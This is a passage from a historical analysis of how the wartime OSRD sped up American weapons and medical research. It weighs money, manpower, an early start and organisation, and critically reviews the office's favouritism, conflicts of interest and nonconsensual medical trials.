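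Counts of the contracts also differ. Gross and Sampat counted more than 2,200 in archival records for 1940 to 1945. Their 2022 paper gives over 2,500 by mid-1946, but the parts it lists (1,500 from the NDRC, 570 from the CMR and roughly 100 for atomic research) add up to about 2,170. The higher total may include contracts outside those three groups, or from the final year. The average contract was worth about $215,000 on the higher count and $245,000 on the lower one, so the difference hardly affects the argument about money.

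### Was the budget really unlimited?

Gross and Sampat call the office's budget "(effectively) unrestricted", and Baxter says money never limited its work. This was truer in 1943 than in 1940. At a breakfast meeting in June 1940, Bush suggested that the new committee might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of the others thought very high, according to Baxter. Within weeks he asked for $10 million, and he received $6.5 million. The committee spent almost all of it, so a larger allocation might have let it do more.

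Bush also underestimated the second year. In April 1941 he expected to need $11 million for the year beginning that July, and by August his estimate had risen to almost $26 million, according to letters that Owens cites in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*. The office eventually spent $39.6 million. If the government had held Bush to his April estimate, he would have had to refuse or stop most of that year's work. He could ask for more money, although it did not always arrive on time, as when the July 1941 appropriations came late.

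The Army and Navy were another source of funds. In June 1940 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed the idea of the NDRC taking over some Army research and was willing to transfer money to pay for it. He expected the Army's laboratories to be so busy with urgent purchasing that they would probably have more research money than they could use. On 17 June General Arnold took Bush to Wright Field, the Army's aviation research centre, to look for projects to hand over.

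Marshall's offer is evidence against money as the main explanation, since it means that the Army was about to run short of people and laboratories to spend its research money on. According to NIST's history of its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, Congress gave the military every dollar it requested for research in the decade before the war, yet the country was still badly unprepared. This shows that Congress was not the main obstacle, but the Army had not requested much, so its laboratories may still have had too little.

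The 1941 executive order gave the services only a general permission to transfer money to Bush's office. Transfers let the Army pay for work it wanted without Bush having to ask Congress for more money. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending for the President, argued with Bush about how easily he could get these transfers and who would supervise them. The Bureau presumably worried about losing track of the total. Owens cites letters on allotments and transfers dated from July 1941 to April 1943. It is unclear whether the argument delayed any research.

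By then Congress had become very generous. For the 1944 fiscal year it approved Bush's entire request of $135,982,500. The Harvard Crimson reported that this was $12 million more than Congress gave the War Production Board and five other war agencies combined. The budget was more flexible than unlimited, since Bush usually got more money when he needed it but had to keep asking in the first two years.

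### The medical committees that had no money

A lack of money clearly held back medical research. The National Research Council's medical committees already had specialists and a list of problems a year before the CMR existed. The Council hoped to start new research on problems doctors knew too little about, but Gross and Sampat write that it "never had a budget" for this.

The experts and many of the problems stayed the same when the CMR brought funding in 1941, but a favourable review could now lead to a paid project.

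The lack of money therefore delayed medical research by up to a year. The real delay was probably shorter, because the committees would have needed part of that year anyway to study the problems and find researchers. The comparison isn't perfect, since the CMR also brought the power to sign contracts, though that power would have been of little use without funds.

Early uranium research had the opposite problem. In 1939 and 1940 private foundations paid for most of the university work on separating uranium and chain reactions. The government began supporting the research in 1940, but *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, reports that scientists found the pace too leisurely and doubted that their work had high priority. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley (separate from the one at MIT), was among the most impatient. More money might have helped,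 but the scientists also wanted someone in Washington to treat the problem as urgent.

### Paying to try several methods at once

Money saved the most time when nobody knew which method would work. An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form that is very hard to separate from common uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor can make from uranium. In December 1941, none of the several possible ways to get either material had worked on a large scale.

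Bush divided the work among three programme chiefs. Harold Urey took gas diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water, Lawrence took electromagnetic separation and plutonium, and Arthur Compton of the University of Chicago took chain reactions and the theory of the weapon. Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer from Standard Oil, supervised engineering studies and the building of pilot plants. On 18 December the atomic section's committee gave Lawrence $400,000 to continue his electromagnetic work, according to the Nuclear Museum. His method had so far separated only microscopic quantities.

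Paying to test several methods at once can save time. Suppose each of three methods takes a year to test and has a 40 per cent chance of working, whatever happens to the others. If a sponsor tests all three at once, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78), and the search takes a year. If the sponsor tests them one at a time and stops at the first success, the chance is the same, but the search takes almost two years on average (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² = 1.96). Testing all three at once therefore saves about a year on average, but the sponsor pays for about one more test.

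The saving is smaller if one problem, such as a shortage of uranium, could stop all three methods. It also depends on having three groups of scientists. The NDRC and the CMR both paid for rival approaches to uncertain problems, but they had to rank their projects because there were not enough elite scientists and materials for all of them. Radar, fission and penicillin ranked near the top.

With enough money, a buyer could also save time by starting to build a factory before the research was finished. If research takes two years and a plant takes another two, starting the plant halfway through the research saves a year. The buyer has to be able to afford the loss if the plant turns out to be useless. The atomic project took this risk on a huge scale, and the Navy took it on a smaller scale when it hired Crosley to prepare to make the fuze.

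In late 1941, Bush was waiting for a decision about producing the bomb, not for funds. *The Manhattan Project* reports that when he discussed it with Roosevelt that October, the President said he could find a way to finance it and told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. While he waited, Bush organised the three programmes and the engineering group, and had them in place before Roosevelt's written approval came back on 19 January 1942.

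### Why money could not buy more physicists

Baxter says the speed with which a country can introduce a new weapon depends partly on how open its armed forces are to new ideas, how advanced its technology is, and how many good scientists it has. He does not mention money there. In his 1945 report, Bush called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new scientific knowledge and its use.

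The office could move scientists from other work and retrain them, but it couldn't train many new ones during the war. Bush wrote that it took at least six years to get from college entry to a doctorate, so someone who entered college when Roosevelt created the NDRC would not have finished before 1946. Time magazine reported, apparently before Pearl Harbor, that about 1,500 American physicists, or one in four, were working on defence problems, and that about 100 more were joining them each month. At that rate, it would have taken almost four years to bring in the rest.

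Some skills became scarce even inside the laboratories. In May 1944 Karl Compton said of nineteen Radiation Laboratory researchers, seventeen of them under 26, that probably fewer than a dozen other people in the world could do their job. Compton was trying to protect them from the draft and may have exaggerated, but higher salaries would not have produced another group like it in 1944. The draft took only 64 of the 9,766 people for whom the office and its contractors requested deferments, although they did not request them for many others.

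Manpower therefore explains more of what the office could do than money does. Bush's budget paid these people's salaries and bought their equipment, but universities, foundations and companies had paid to train them over the previous decades. An agency with the same budget in a country with fewer physicists would have worked much more slowly.

### What the Tizard mission brought

Sir Henry Tizard led a British scientific mission to Washington in the autumn of 1940. It brought data, blueprints and prototypes from many fields and received American secrets in return. The most important item it brought was the cavity magnetron, which Baxter called "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The exchanges that followed also covered the proximity fuze and whether an atomic bomb was possible.

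Radar finds a target by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echo. To find the target's direction accurately, it needs a narrow beam, and the beam's width depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For the same beam width, 10-centimetre waves need an antenna only a fifteenth as wide as 1.5-metre waves do, so an accurate set can fit in an aircraft.

Short radar waves are of little use without a powerful transmitter. The strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling a radar's range takes sixteen times as much power if nothing else changes. The magnetron could produce strong pulses at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The NDRC's Microwave Committee, led by Alfred Loomis, had been looking for such a device.

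The committee and the British visitors planned the basic American research programme in three weeks, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later research centre at the university. Several companies were interested in the work, but Loomis wanted a new laboratory that could draw on industry, universities and the military. Karl Compton hesitated to put it at MIT because of the effect on the campus, but the committee persuaded him.

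It's impossible to say how long the Americans would have taken to invent an equally good tube. The Nuclear Museum says that truly useful wartime radar became realistic only after the British disclosed the magnetron, which would mean that this gift did more to speed up radar than any saving in paperwork. Yet the British could get a programme going in three weeks because the Microwave Committee already existed and had money to spend. Japanese scientists had designed their own magnetrons, but Japan's radar still fell years behind.

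The mission also removed an obstacle by giving the Americans information that their future ally had and they lacked. Both countries kept offices in each other's capitals for the rest of the war to pass on results. In 1943 Compton took a group to Britain, and the visit led to agreements that divided radar research between the two countries. The agreements reduced the need for scientists, who were harder to get than money.

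### How much of the science already existed

James Conant wrote after the war that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that during the war "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Bush agreed that most war research had applied existing knowledge. Both men had a reason to stress this, because Bush was asking the government to pay for basic research in peacetime.

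Earlier science explains some of the speed of wartime radar development. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1886 that solid objects reflect radio waves. In 1922 Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young of the Navy noticed that a steamer on the Potomac distorted a radio signal, and suggested using the effect to detect enemy ships in fog or darkness. By 1930 the Naval Research Laboratory had observed reflections from aircraft. When war broke out in 1939, the United States, Britain, France and Germany all had secret radar programmes. The Radiation Laboratory did not take radar from the first idea to mass production in five years, because it started with a known principle and, thanks to the British, the most difficult component.

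Penicillin had also been discovered more than a decade before the CMR took it up. Such projects look unusually fast compared with the prewar assumption that a new weapon took four years, because those four years were counted from the first idea.

The proximity fuze is a fairer comparison, because Section T had to design most of the shell fuze itself. Factories were producing it in quantity by September 1942, about 25 months after the first meeting with the Navy. That is just over half of four years, but the four-year figure was only an assumption, and Section T could start from existing miniature radio tubes.

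### Wartime motivation and the early start

People probably worked harder because of the war. The United States drafted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the forces. "Human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle," Conant wrote in 1947. Nobody can measure how many months this saved, but it must have made scientists more willing to move across the country, take up unfamiliar subjects and work long hours.

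Conant's explanation fits the later years better than the early ones. About three-quarters of the leading physicists had joined the war effort by October 1941, before most Americans had a relative in battle. Fear of Germany may have motivated them instead. Patriotism also sometimes hurt the laboratories, because hundreds or perhaps thousands of scientists the office needed chose to join the armed forces, according to Baxter.

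The office's speed also depends on when one starts counting. Bush's committee, the NDRC, had eighteen months to work before Pearl Harbor. Owens compares this with the War Industries Board, which organised American industry in the First World War and did not become effective until months after the country had entered a much shorter conflict. By December 1941 the NDRC's contractors had made real progress on rockets, incendiaries, the fuze and a better way to manufacture the explosive RDX. They delivered their first microwave radar set to the services within the next few months. The fuze was first used successfully in combat 13 months after Pearl Harbor, but contractors had already worked on it for 16 months before the attack.

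## How much of the speed can faster organisation explain?

An office can deliver a weapon sooner by starting earlier or by working faster. The NDRC was created on 27 June 1940, more than 17 months before Pearl Harbor, so some of its apparent speed came from starting early.

### What the head start was worth

The proximity fuze had its first success in combat in January 1943, just under 29 months after Section T's first meeting with the Navy. If Section T had started on the day of Pearl Harbor and worked at the same rate, that success would have come around the beginning of May 1944. To achieve it by January 1943, the section would have had to do the same work in 13 months, more than twice as fast. Radar also benefited from starting before Pearl Harbor. Gross and Sampat note that the Radiation Laboratory was already testing sets from the roofs of MIT buildings by January 1941.

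A later start would probably have delayed the fuze by less than the full 17 months, because people worked harder after the attack. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes a "steady grind" that became a sprint once the United States was at war. If a Section T founded in December 1941 had worked 50% faster than the real one, it would have needed about 19 months and finished in July 1943, six months later than the real one did. On these assumptions, the head start brought the fuze forward by six to sixteen months.

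Bush deserves some credit as an organiser for the early start, since he did not wait for Congress. But the decision to begin in June 1940 mattered more than the design of the committee, because a much clumsier agency founded on the same day would also have had 17 months to work before the United States entered the war.

### The arithmetic of removing delay

The critical path of a project is the chain of steps that sets its total length. Shortening any other step does not end the project sooner. If friction takes up a share *f* of the critical path, and a better organisation cuts that friction to one *k*th of its former length, then:

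speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a project lasts 30 months, including six months of waiting for approvals, so *f* is 0.2. If a new agency gets through the approvals in half a month, *k* is 12, and the project runs 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/12) ≈ 1.22 times as fast, finishing in 24.5 months. Abolishing approvals would raise the speedup only to 1.25, because 24 months of other work would remain. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

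| Friction's share of the critical path | Friction halved | Friction cut twelvefold | Friction abolished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2.00 |

The formula can also be used to estimate how much friction a given speedup implies. The fuze reached quantity production in about 25 months, 1.9 times as fast as the prewar assumption of four years. If removing friction explained the whole speedup, friction must have taken up at least 23 of the 48 months, which no one has shown.

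The formula applies only when the steps follow one another, and Bush's office often ran them at the same time. Suppose contract talks take up four of the invented project's six months of approvals, and the laboratory works during the talks under a letter of intent. The project then takes 26 months, and signing contracts twelve times faster would not shorten it further.

Overlapping steps can also save time, even when no step gets shorter. For example, a sponsor can start building a factory before the research is finished, which Baxter calls the "telescoping of stages". The sponsor needs both spare money and the authority to take the risk, so the saving comes partly from resources and partly from organisation.

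Speeding up one chain of steps can also save less time than expected because a parallel chain becomes the slowest. If the hypothetical project also needs a machine tool that takes 27 months to arrive, cutting five and a half months of approvals saves only three months, because the project must then wait for the tool.

Finally, the formula assumes that organisation doesn't change how long the research itself takes. A good organisation might shorten it, for example by warning one laboratory that another has already tried a method and failed, while a bad one might lengthen it by spending two years on the wrong question. Uranium research shows how much this can matter, because the same office ran it first slowly and then quickly.

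### Uranium under Briggs

In the autumn of 1939, Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium after Alexander Sachs brought him a letter from Albert Einstein. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it. Physicists wanted to know whether uranium mixed with graphite, a form of carbon, could sustain a chain reaction. That depended partly on how many neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, the carbon would absorb. On 1 November the committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to find out.

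According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Briggs did not report the first transfer of money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, until 20 February 1940. Most people at a meeting in April seemed to think the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendation because Columbia University was about to finish a measurement. On 15 June a group of physicists advised spending about $40,000 on further measurements and $100,000 on materials for a larger experiment.

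The NDRC took over the committee that same month, but its quick procedures were not enough to speed up the uranium work. Columbia's $40,000 contract took effect on 1 November, four and a half months after the physicists' advice, and Columbia spent very little before then. The NDRC's chemists, by contrast, had been at work since September without waiting for their contracts. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000, while the year-old Radiation Laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

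Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the physical measurements. Smyth records that George Pegram of Columbia told Briggs in August 1940 that the key quantities were hard to measure accurately without large amounts of material. Faster approval could have let the researchers buy graphite sooner, but the measurements would still have been difficult.

Much of the rest came from doubt about whether uranium had any military use. The NDRC's leaders disagreed, according to Gross and Sampat, so they appointed outside physicists to advise them. James Conant wanted to shelve the project until after the war.

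Briggs's committee also seems to have been holding back work that others would have funded. In 1941, after Ernest Lawrence complained about the slow pace, Bush made him an adviser to Briggs. *The Manhattan Project* reports that this quickly brought money for plutonium research at Berkeley and for a mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, at Minnesota. The appointment cost nothing and came before the British evidence that persuaded Bush to expand the programme.

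### What changed in late 1941

That evidence came from the MAUD Committee, a British group set up in the spring of 1940 to study whether an atomic weapon was possible. In July 1941 Bush and Conant received a draft of its report, which argued that enough nearly pure uranium-235 could fission with fast neutrons, as a bomb would require. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a review by the National Academy of Sciences had disappointed Bush just days earlier.

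On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. He did not wait for the Academy's next review, which arrived on 6 November and largely agreed with the British, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. On 28 November he told the NDRC that he was taking the uranium work away from it.

The new arrangement shortened the route to a contract. Previously, the full uranium committee made recommendations, which Briggs passed to the NDRC. Now Briggs and Conant talked to the scientist in charge of a method and went straight to Bush, while a separate Planning Board recommended the engineering contracts. Conant announced the change to the uranium section on 6 December. Bush had not formally consulted its members, but Smyth, who was one of them, says most of them strongly favoured it. Twelve days after the announcement, Lawrence received $400,000 for a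 single method, more than the NDRC had approved for all sixteen projects up to November.

Authority, money and evidence all changed within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Authority seems the weakest explanation for the decision itself, because Bush had been in charge of Briggs since June 1940 and could have reorganised the work at any time. He also kept Briggs as chairman after December 1941.

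Money is not a much better explanation. The Department of Energy describes the earlier period as one of "too little money and no deadlines", but the NDRC was spending millions on radar in those months. Uranium research was short of money mainly because Bush and his colleagues had not chosen to give it more.

New evidence fits the timing best. The Nuclear Museum calls the British report the proof that Bush and Conant had been waiting for. The museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) records Conant's change of mind. In September 1941 he told the scientists that he had argued for putting uranium "in wraps for the duration of the war", but that now they had plans for a definite weapon, nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got". Pearl Harbor added urgency and removed any hesitation about cost, but it can't explain a reorganisation that Bush had announced nine days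 earlier.

Organisation does explain how quickly money followed the decision, and it may also explain why the decision came so late. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had pressed for the research since 1939, thought so. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting, he wrote that the administrators' attitude to scientists had "crippled" the work from the start and that the country had presumably lost its early lead. He had a grievance, but the small sums recorded in Smyth's history support part of his complaint. The British committee started about six months after Briggs's and still reached a convincing answer first. If Briggs had pressed the question of a bomb as hard as the British did in 1940, Bush might have had his evidence months earlier.

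### Penicillin and the token contracts

The CMR's penicillin programme is a better test of the effect of organisation alone, because the committee coordinated companies that were spending their own money. In 1941 Howard Florey, whose Oxford laboratory had purified the drug, came to the United States because British companies could not make enough for human tests. Alfred Richards, the CMR's chairman, promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

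Producers made penicillin by growing mould, and yields were tiny. In late 1941 the CMR brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together with a Department of Agriculture laboratory whose staff knew how to grow moulds in quantity. The companies were reluctant because they would have to build production lines at their own expense for a known molecule that none of them could patent, and because joint research by competitors sometimes drew the attention of antitrust investigators. The CMR negotiated waivers from antitrust scrutiny, passed information between the companies and showed them evidence that the drug worked. It also helped them get equipment through the War Production Board and found academics to test their samples.

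The companies agreed to let the CMR organise the clinical trials while penicillin was scarce. A committee of the National Research Council gave hospitals the drug free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Without this arrangement, each company would have had to collect its own evidence from far fewer patients.

By 1942 the companies were making 40 million units of penicillin a month, four times as much as the year before. That was enough to treat about forty patients. Output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944, almost 3,000 times as much. The CMR had little to do with that expansion. The War Production Board recruited twenty companies and provided materials, expertise and some money, and another government agency helped to build the plants. Easier coordination probably brought the companies in sooner, but making enough penicillin for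 an army also required factories.

The CMR also backed an attempt to make penicillin synthetically, which would have avoided growing mould. Several leading companies were already working on this, so the CMR gave them token contracts, which paid nothing but committed them to common rules on patents and information exchange. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part in the synthetic programme. Some scientists promised results within months, but the chemistry proved much harder than they expected. The CMR closed the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful.

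The token contracts did not produce a drug, which suggests that friction between competitors was not the main obstacle. The evidence is imperfect, since Gross and Sampat report that British and American researchers still shared too little and could not get enough penicillin for their experiments. But the chemistry was at least part of the problem, and contracts could not make it less difficult. The knowledge gained was useful in the 1950s, when companies developed partly synthetic penicillins.

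The synthetic programme may even have delayed the natural one, because some companies allegedly hesitated to build fermentation plants that a synthetic drug could have made worthless. Trying several methods at once saves time only if pursuing one doesn't discourage people from pursuing the others.

### The shared survey of malaria drugs

Malaria was a different problem, because there were thousands of candidate drugs to test. The standard treatment was quinine, which comes from tree bark, and Japan cut off nearly all the American supply when it seized Java in 1942. The CMR paid laboratories to make and test substitutes, and ran a central survey that catalogued the compounds and circulated the results.

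Companies did not want to reveal promising compounds to their competitors, so the survey let them submit some information in confidence. More than 100 companies and institutions contributed. Many of the companies never signed a formal contract, perhaps because they disliked the short-form patent clause. The survey therefore got information that the office's normal terms might have kept out. Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure than the programme's leader, William Mansfield Clark, would allow. Clark's caution presumably kept some companies in the programme but slowed the sharing of information.

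Gross and Sampat explain that the survey helped the CMR cover the whole range of candidates without repeating tests. Laboratories tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. If, without the survey, one animal test in ten had repeated another laboratory's work, the same effort would have covered about 12,600 compounds. Avoiding that duplication would be a useful gain for very few resources, though it would not have shortened any single trial.

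The malaria programme's quickest gain came from resolving doubts about an existing drug and having a commander enforce its use. The programme's best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug that had been sold in the United States before the war. They had resisted it because the American version upset their stomachs and discoloured their skin, and nobody knew whether the drug itself or the way American companies made it was to blame. In 1943 researchers established that atabrine was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

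### The First World War

The War Industries Board of 1917 and 1918 also relied on people from private institutions for national planning. Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, calls its success modest and gives reasons why Bush's office did better. One is organisational, since the Board could do little more than advise, while Bush could sign contracts. But Bush also started earlier, had a longer war to work in, and could call on a stronger federal administration and far more research laboratories. The Board's job was also different, since it was mobilising factories.

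The length of the war may matter most. The United States fought for only 19 months in 1917 and 1918. The proximity fuze took 29 months, so even if Bush's office had started work on it when Congress declared war in April 1917, the fuze would not have reached combat before the armistice. Baxter names poison gas and the tank as the only important weapons that any country developed after the fighting began in 1914. That poor record reflects a shorter war and less advanced technology as well as weaker organisation.

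### Britain and Germany

Britain's scattered research groups produced both the magnetron and the report that persuaded Bush to take uranium seriously. This is strong evidence that quick results did not require a single independent office. The British groups answered the most important question about uranium faster than Bush's unified system did.

Britain had some advantages over the United States. Its scientists had started defence work earlier, and Churchill took a personal interest in weapons. Two refugees from Nazi rule, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, did the theoretical work that the MAUD report drew on. Britain's main disadvantage was a shortage of people and factories. It left plutonium and the radio fuze for shells to the Americans, and Florey had to cross the Atlantic to get penicillin made. The British system may have been as good as Bush's at starting projects and still have needed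 American resources to finish them.

Germany had excellent scientists and industrial laboratories, but Baxter thinks it made "almost every conceivable blunder" in organising them. Its leaders left most academic scientists out of war research and drafted thousands of others. Hitler stopped basic research on radar in 1940, and it did not resume until 1942. A representative of one large electrical company said that only one of its engineers had ever been allowed to see its best radar sets in use. In his 1968 foreword to Baxter, Bush wrote that the German groups hated one another more than the enemy.

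Many of these mistakes were more strategic than administrative. German leaders expected to win quickly with the weapons they had, and in a short war it would have made sense to leave physicists in their universities. Even a perfectly run research office would have achieved little if Hitler had given it nothing to do. Germany had also driven out scientists who then worked for its enemies, and Allied bombing delayed its production of flying bombs and rockets.

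German research improved during the war. Officials began to bring academics into war work in 1942, and Baxter considers the second half of the war far more productive than the first, especially in aerodynamics and ordnance. Better organisation probably helped, but by then the Germans had also lost hope of a quick victory. Like the Americans after Pearl Harbor, they became better organised and more frightened at about the same time.

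Britain and the United States both had a close partnership between civilians and officers. The historian Richard Overy, whom Owens cites, attributes their success in mobilising industry to bringing civilian managers into weapons development and respecting companies' interests. This suggests that trust and shared information mattered, and a country can have both under either a central office or scattered committees.

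### A range for organisation's share

The fuze provides a rough estimate of how much faster procedures sped up one successful project. Baxter's figures suggest that quick approval saved up to a fortnight. Waiting for a signed contract might ordinarily have added about two months, or nearly seven if every contract had been as late as Linus Pauling's. An agency with neither quick approvals nor letters of intent might therefore have taken between two and a half and seven and a half months longer. The project took 29 months, so on these estimates Bush's procedures made the work between 1.09 and 1.26 times as fast. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because clerks would have hurried if a laboratory had been standing idle.

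This gain was smaller than the one the fuze got from its early start, unless work after Pearl Harbor would have gone very much faster. It leaves out the at least two months that early factory preparations saved, and the projects that close contact with users kept from failing. After reading hundreds of files on ordinary contracts, Owens thought that the ability to move comfortably between universities, companies, the military and government had mattered most.

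There is also testimony from the Bureau of the Budget, which had no stake in praising Bush and had argued with him over money. In August 1944 its staff attributed the office's success "in large measure" to the office's independence. But they were judging its overall success, which includes choosing good problems as well as solving them quickly.

Organisation could also slow work down. Caution delayed uranium research by perhaps a year under the same office that had radar running within months, and antagonism between the Navy and civilian experts slowed the campaign against submarines. An average over all the office's projects would have to include these delays, and it might be well below the figure for the fuze.

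Faster organisation probably shortened a typical successful project by roughly a tenth to a quarter, including the time saved by overlapping steps. More money, more scientists and an early start account for most of the rest of the speed-up. The estimate depends heavily on one device and one late contract. Comparing OSRD projects with similar ones that the Army and Navy ran themselves in the same years would test it much better, but nobody seems to have done this.

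## What did the office give up for speed, and who objected?

Bush's office gained some of its speed by skipping checks that slow down a peacetime agency. Its medical arm also paid for trials on people who could not properly consent.

| Safeguard | What it would have protected | What the office did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Taxpayers' money, and outsiders' chance of getting work | Chose contractors from its own survey and its members' acquaintances |
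| Geographic spread | Regions without a leading university | Sent work to the laboratories that could start soonest |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The public, from officials who might favour their own employers | Relied on unpaid scientists who kept their jobs at universities and companies |
| Consent in medical trials | Patients, orphans and prisoners | Paid for trials in asylums, orphanages and prisons |

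### Where the money went

Ten states received about 90 per cent of both NDRC and CMR spending, according to Gross and Sampat. Ten institutions got 60 per cent of the office's money, and MIT, Caltech and Harvard alone got nearly half. All three had a senior member on Bush's committee.

The committee expected criticism for this. It defended its choices by saying that it picked the laboratories that could start soonest, but this defence is least convincing for radar, the largest programme. Gross and Sampat point out that Boston was not a centre of the electronics industry and that MIT had only a handful of scientists who knew about microwaves. But MIT was close to an airport and the sea, which helped with testing, and Bush and Compton's ties to MIT may have influenced the choice.

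The NDRC had a better argument for keeping radar in one place. When the Radiation Laboratory grew very large, someone suggested dividing its work among several universities. The NDRC refused because smaller groups would have been less efficient and harder to coordinate and keep secret. This explains why one university got most of the radar money, but not why that university had to be MIT.

### The effect on regional invention

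Gross and Sampat also studied whether the wartime money had a lasting effect on where Americans invented things. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one county's patents in one field of technology. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD share, which is the proportion of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 using a model that can be written as:

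ln(patents) = *β*ₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for lasting differences in patent numbers between places, and the year effect accounts for national ups and downs. The term *β*ₜ measures how far clusters with a higher OSRD share had pulled ahead in patenting by year *t*.

Before the war, clusters that later got a lot of OSRD work were growing no faster than those that got less. Patenting in the clusters with more OSRD work surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew faster than elsewhere until at least 1970. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

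The most dramatic case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. Its communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back nearly to their old level afterwards, and then climbed to more than ten times the prewar figure by 1965. In funded clusters like this one, new companies started up and others moved in. The wartime contractors and inventors did not produce most of the growth themselves, and it did not depend on continued federal money.

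The office did not choose its contractors at random, so some of these places might have grown quickly anyway. The similar growth rates before the war are good evidence against this, but they can't rule out a postwar change that would have favoured the same places. The study also measures the gap between clusters, which would widen if an engineer moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, even if the country produced no more inventions. The results therefore don't show that neglected regions invented less than they would have without the OSRD. They suggest that choices made to save months in 1940 affected regional economies for decades.

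### Overseeing one's own employer

About 400 people worked for the office without government pay at its wartime peak, according to *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*. They held most of the important posts. This arrangement gave Bush experienced scientists quickly, but many of them still worked for institutions that wanted contracts. Compton supervised radar research while president of MIT, and the committee's first research contract went to Bush's own Carnegie Institution.

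Bush wrote to President Truman in June 1945, in a letter quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' history, that some of the conflict-of-interest laws were very old and that a strict reading would practically prevent any agency that awarded contracts from using volunteers. He added that the office could not have worked as it did without volunteers. Its speed therefore seems to have depended partly on nobody reading those laws strictly during the war.

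Because the contracts paid no profit, officials had less opportunity to enrich their employers. But a university could still gain staff, equipment and a reputation that attracted more work later. Members could recuse themselves from votes on their own institutions with almost no delay. Barring those institutions from contracts would have excluded MIT, Harvard, Caltech and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and would probably have caused serious delays.

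### Medical trials without proper consent

The CMR recommended about 600 research proposals, many of which involved human subjects, according to *Research, Human*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of medical experiments. Researchers tested dysentery vaccines and treatments on children at an Ohio orphanage and on people with intellectual disabilities at institutions in Illinois and New Jersey. Some of the products gave a degree of protection but caused too much fever and soreness for general use.

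Researchers gave influenza vaccines to residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities and patients at a Michigan mental hospital, then deliberately infected them three or six months later. At Manteno State Hospital in Illinois, researchers gave psychotic patients malaria through blood transfusions and then tried drugs on them.

About 500 prisoners volunteered for malaria research at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois. *Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011) quotes a release in which a prisoner accepted "all the risks of this experiment" and gave up any claim against the University of Chicago or the state, for himself and his heirs. The release protected the researchers from lawsuits, but neither they nor the Committee on Medical Research addressed whether a man in prison could freely agree.

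These practices predated the CMR. A Pennsylvania researcher had tested influenza vaccine at two state institutions in 1937. But the war brought federal money, greatly increased the scale, and weakened the general understanding that subjects should agree to an experiment. When the government was drafting men who might die in battle, many researchers thought it acceptable to conscript patients too.

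Nobody seems to have estimated how much time these trials saved. Malaria was uncommon in the United States, so researchers might have waited a long time for enough natural cases. Deliberate infection let them start whenever they had a drug to test. They could still have limited the trials to people who understood the risk and agreed to it. Walter Reed's yellow fever team had recruited paid volunteers under written contracts around 1900, although the contracts understated the danger. Finding and informing volunteers would probably have added weeks or months to a trial, not years.

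The benefits during the war were also uneven. Harcourt dates the start of the Stateville trials to March 1944, when atabrine's safety was already settled, so the trials can't have done much to speed up the choice of the drug most soldiers took. The influenza work more plausibly saved time, because promising results in the institutions led the Army to test the vaccine on students in its training programme.

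Newspapers praised the Stateville prisoners for helping the war effort. After the war, lawyers defending Nazi doctors at Nuremberg compared the concentration camp experiments to American research on prisoners, according to a National Institutes of Health lecture on the trial. The tribunal's code of research ethics began by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. Commentators later treated Stateville as an example of abuse. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* uses the code to reassess whether the prisoners consented voluntarily and whether researchers exploited them.

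### Kilgore's alternative

Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat who supported national planning, persistently criticised the office for relying on big companies and a few universities, and for signing contracts that let companies keep patents. He thought these practices slowed the development of new technology and were unfair to small businesses, independent inventors and less prestigious universities.

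In August 1942 Kilgore introduced a bill to draft all scientists, technicians and laboratories not already doing war work. His revised bill of February 1943 proposed an Office of Scientific and Technological Mobilization directly under the President. The office could enlist scientific staff, take over laboratories, and acquire patents and industrial processes so that others could use them for the war.

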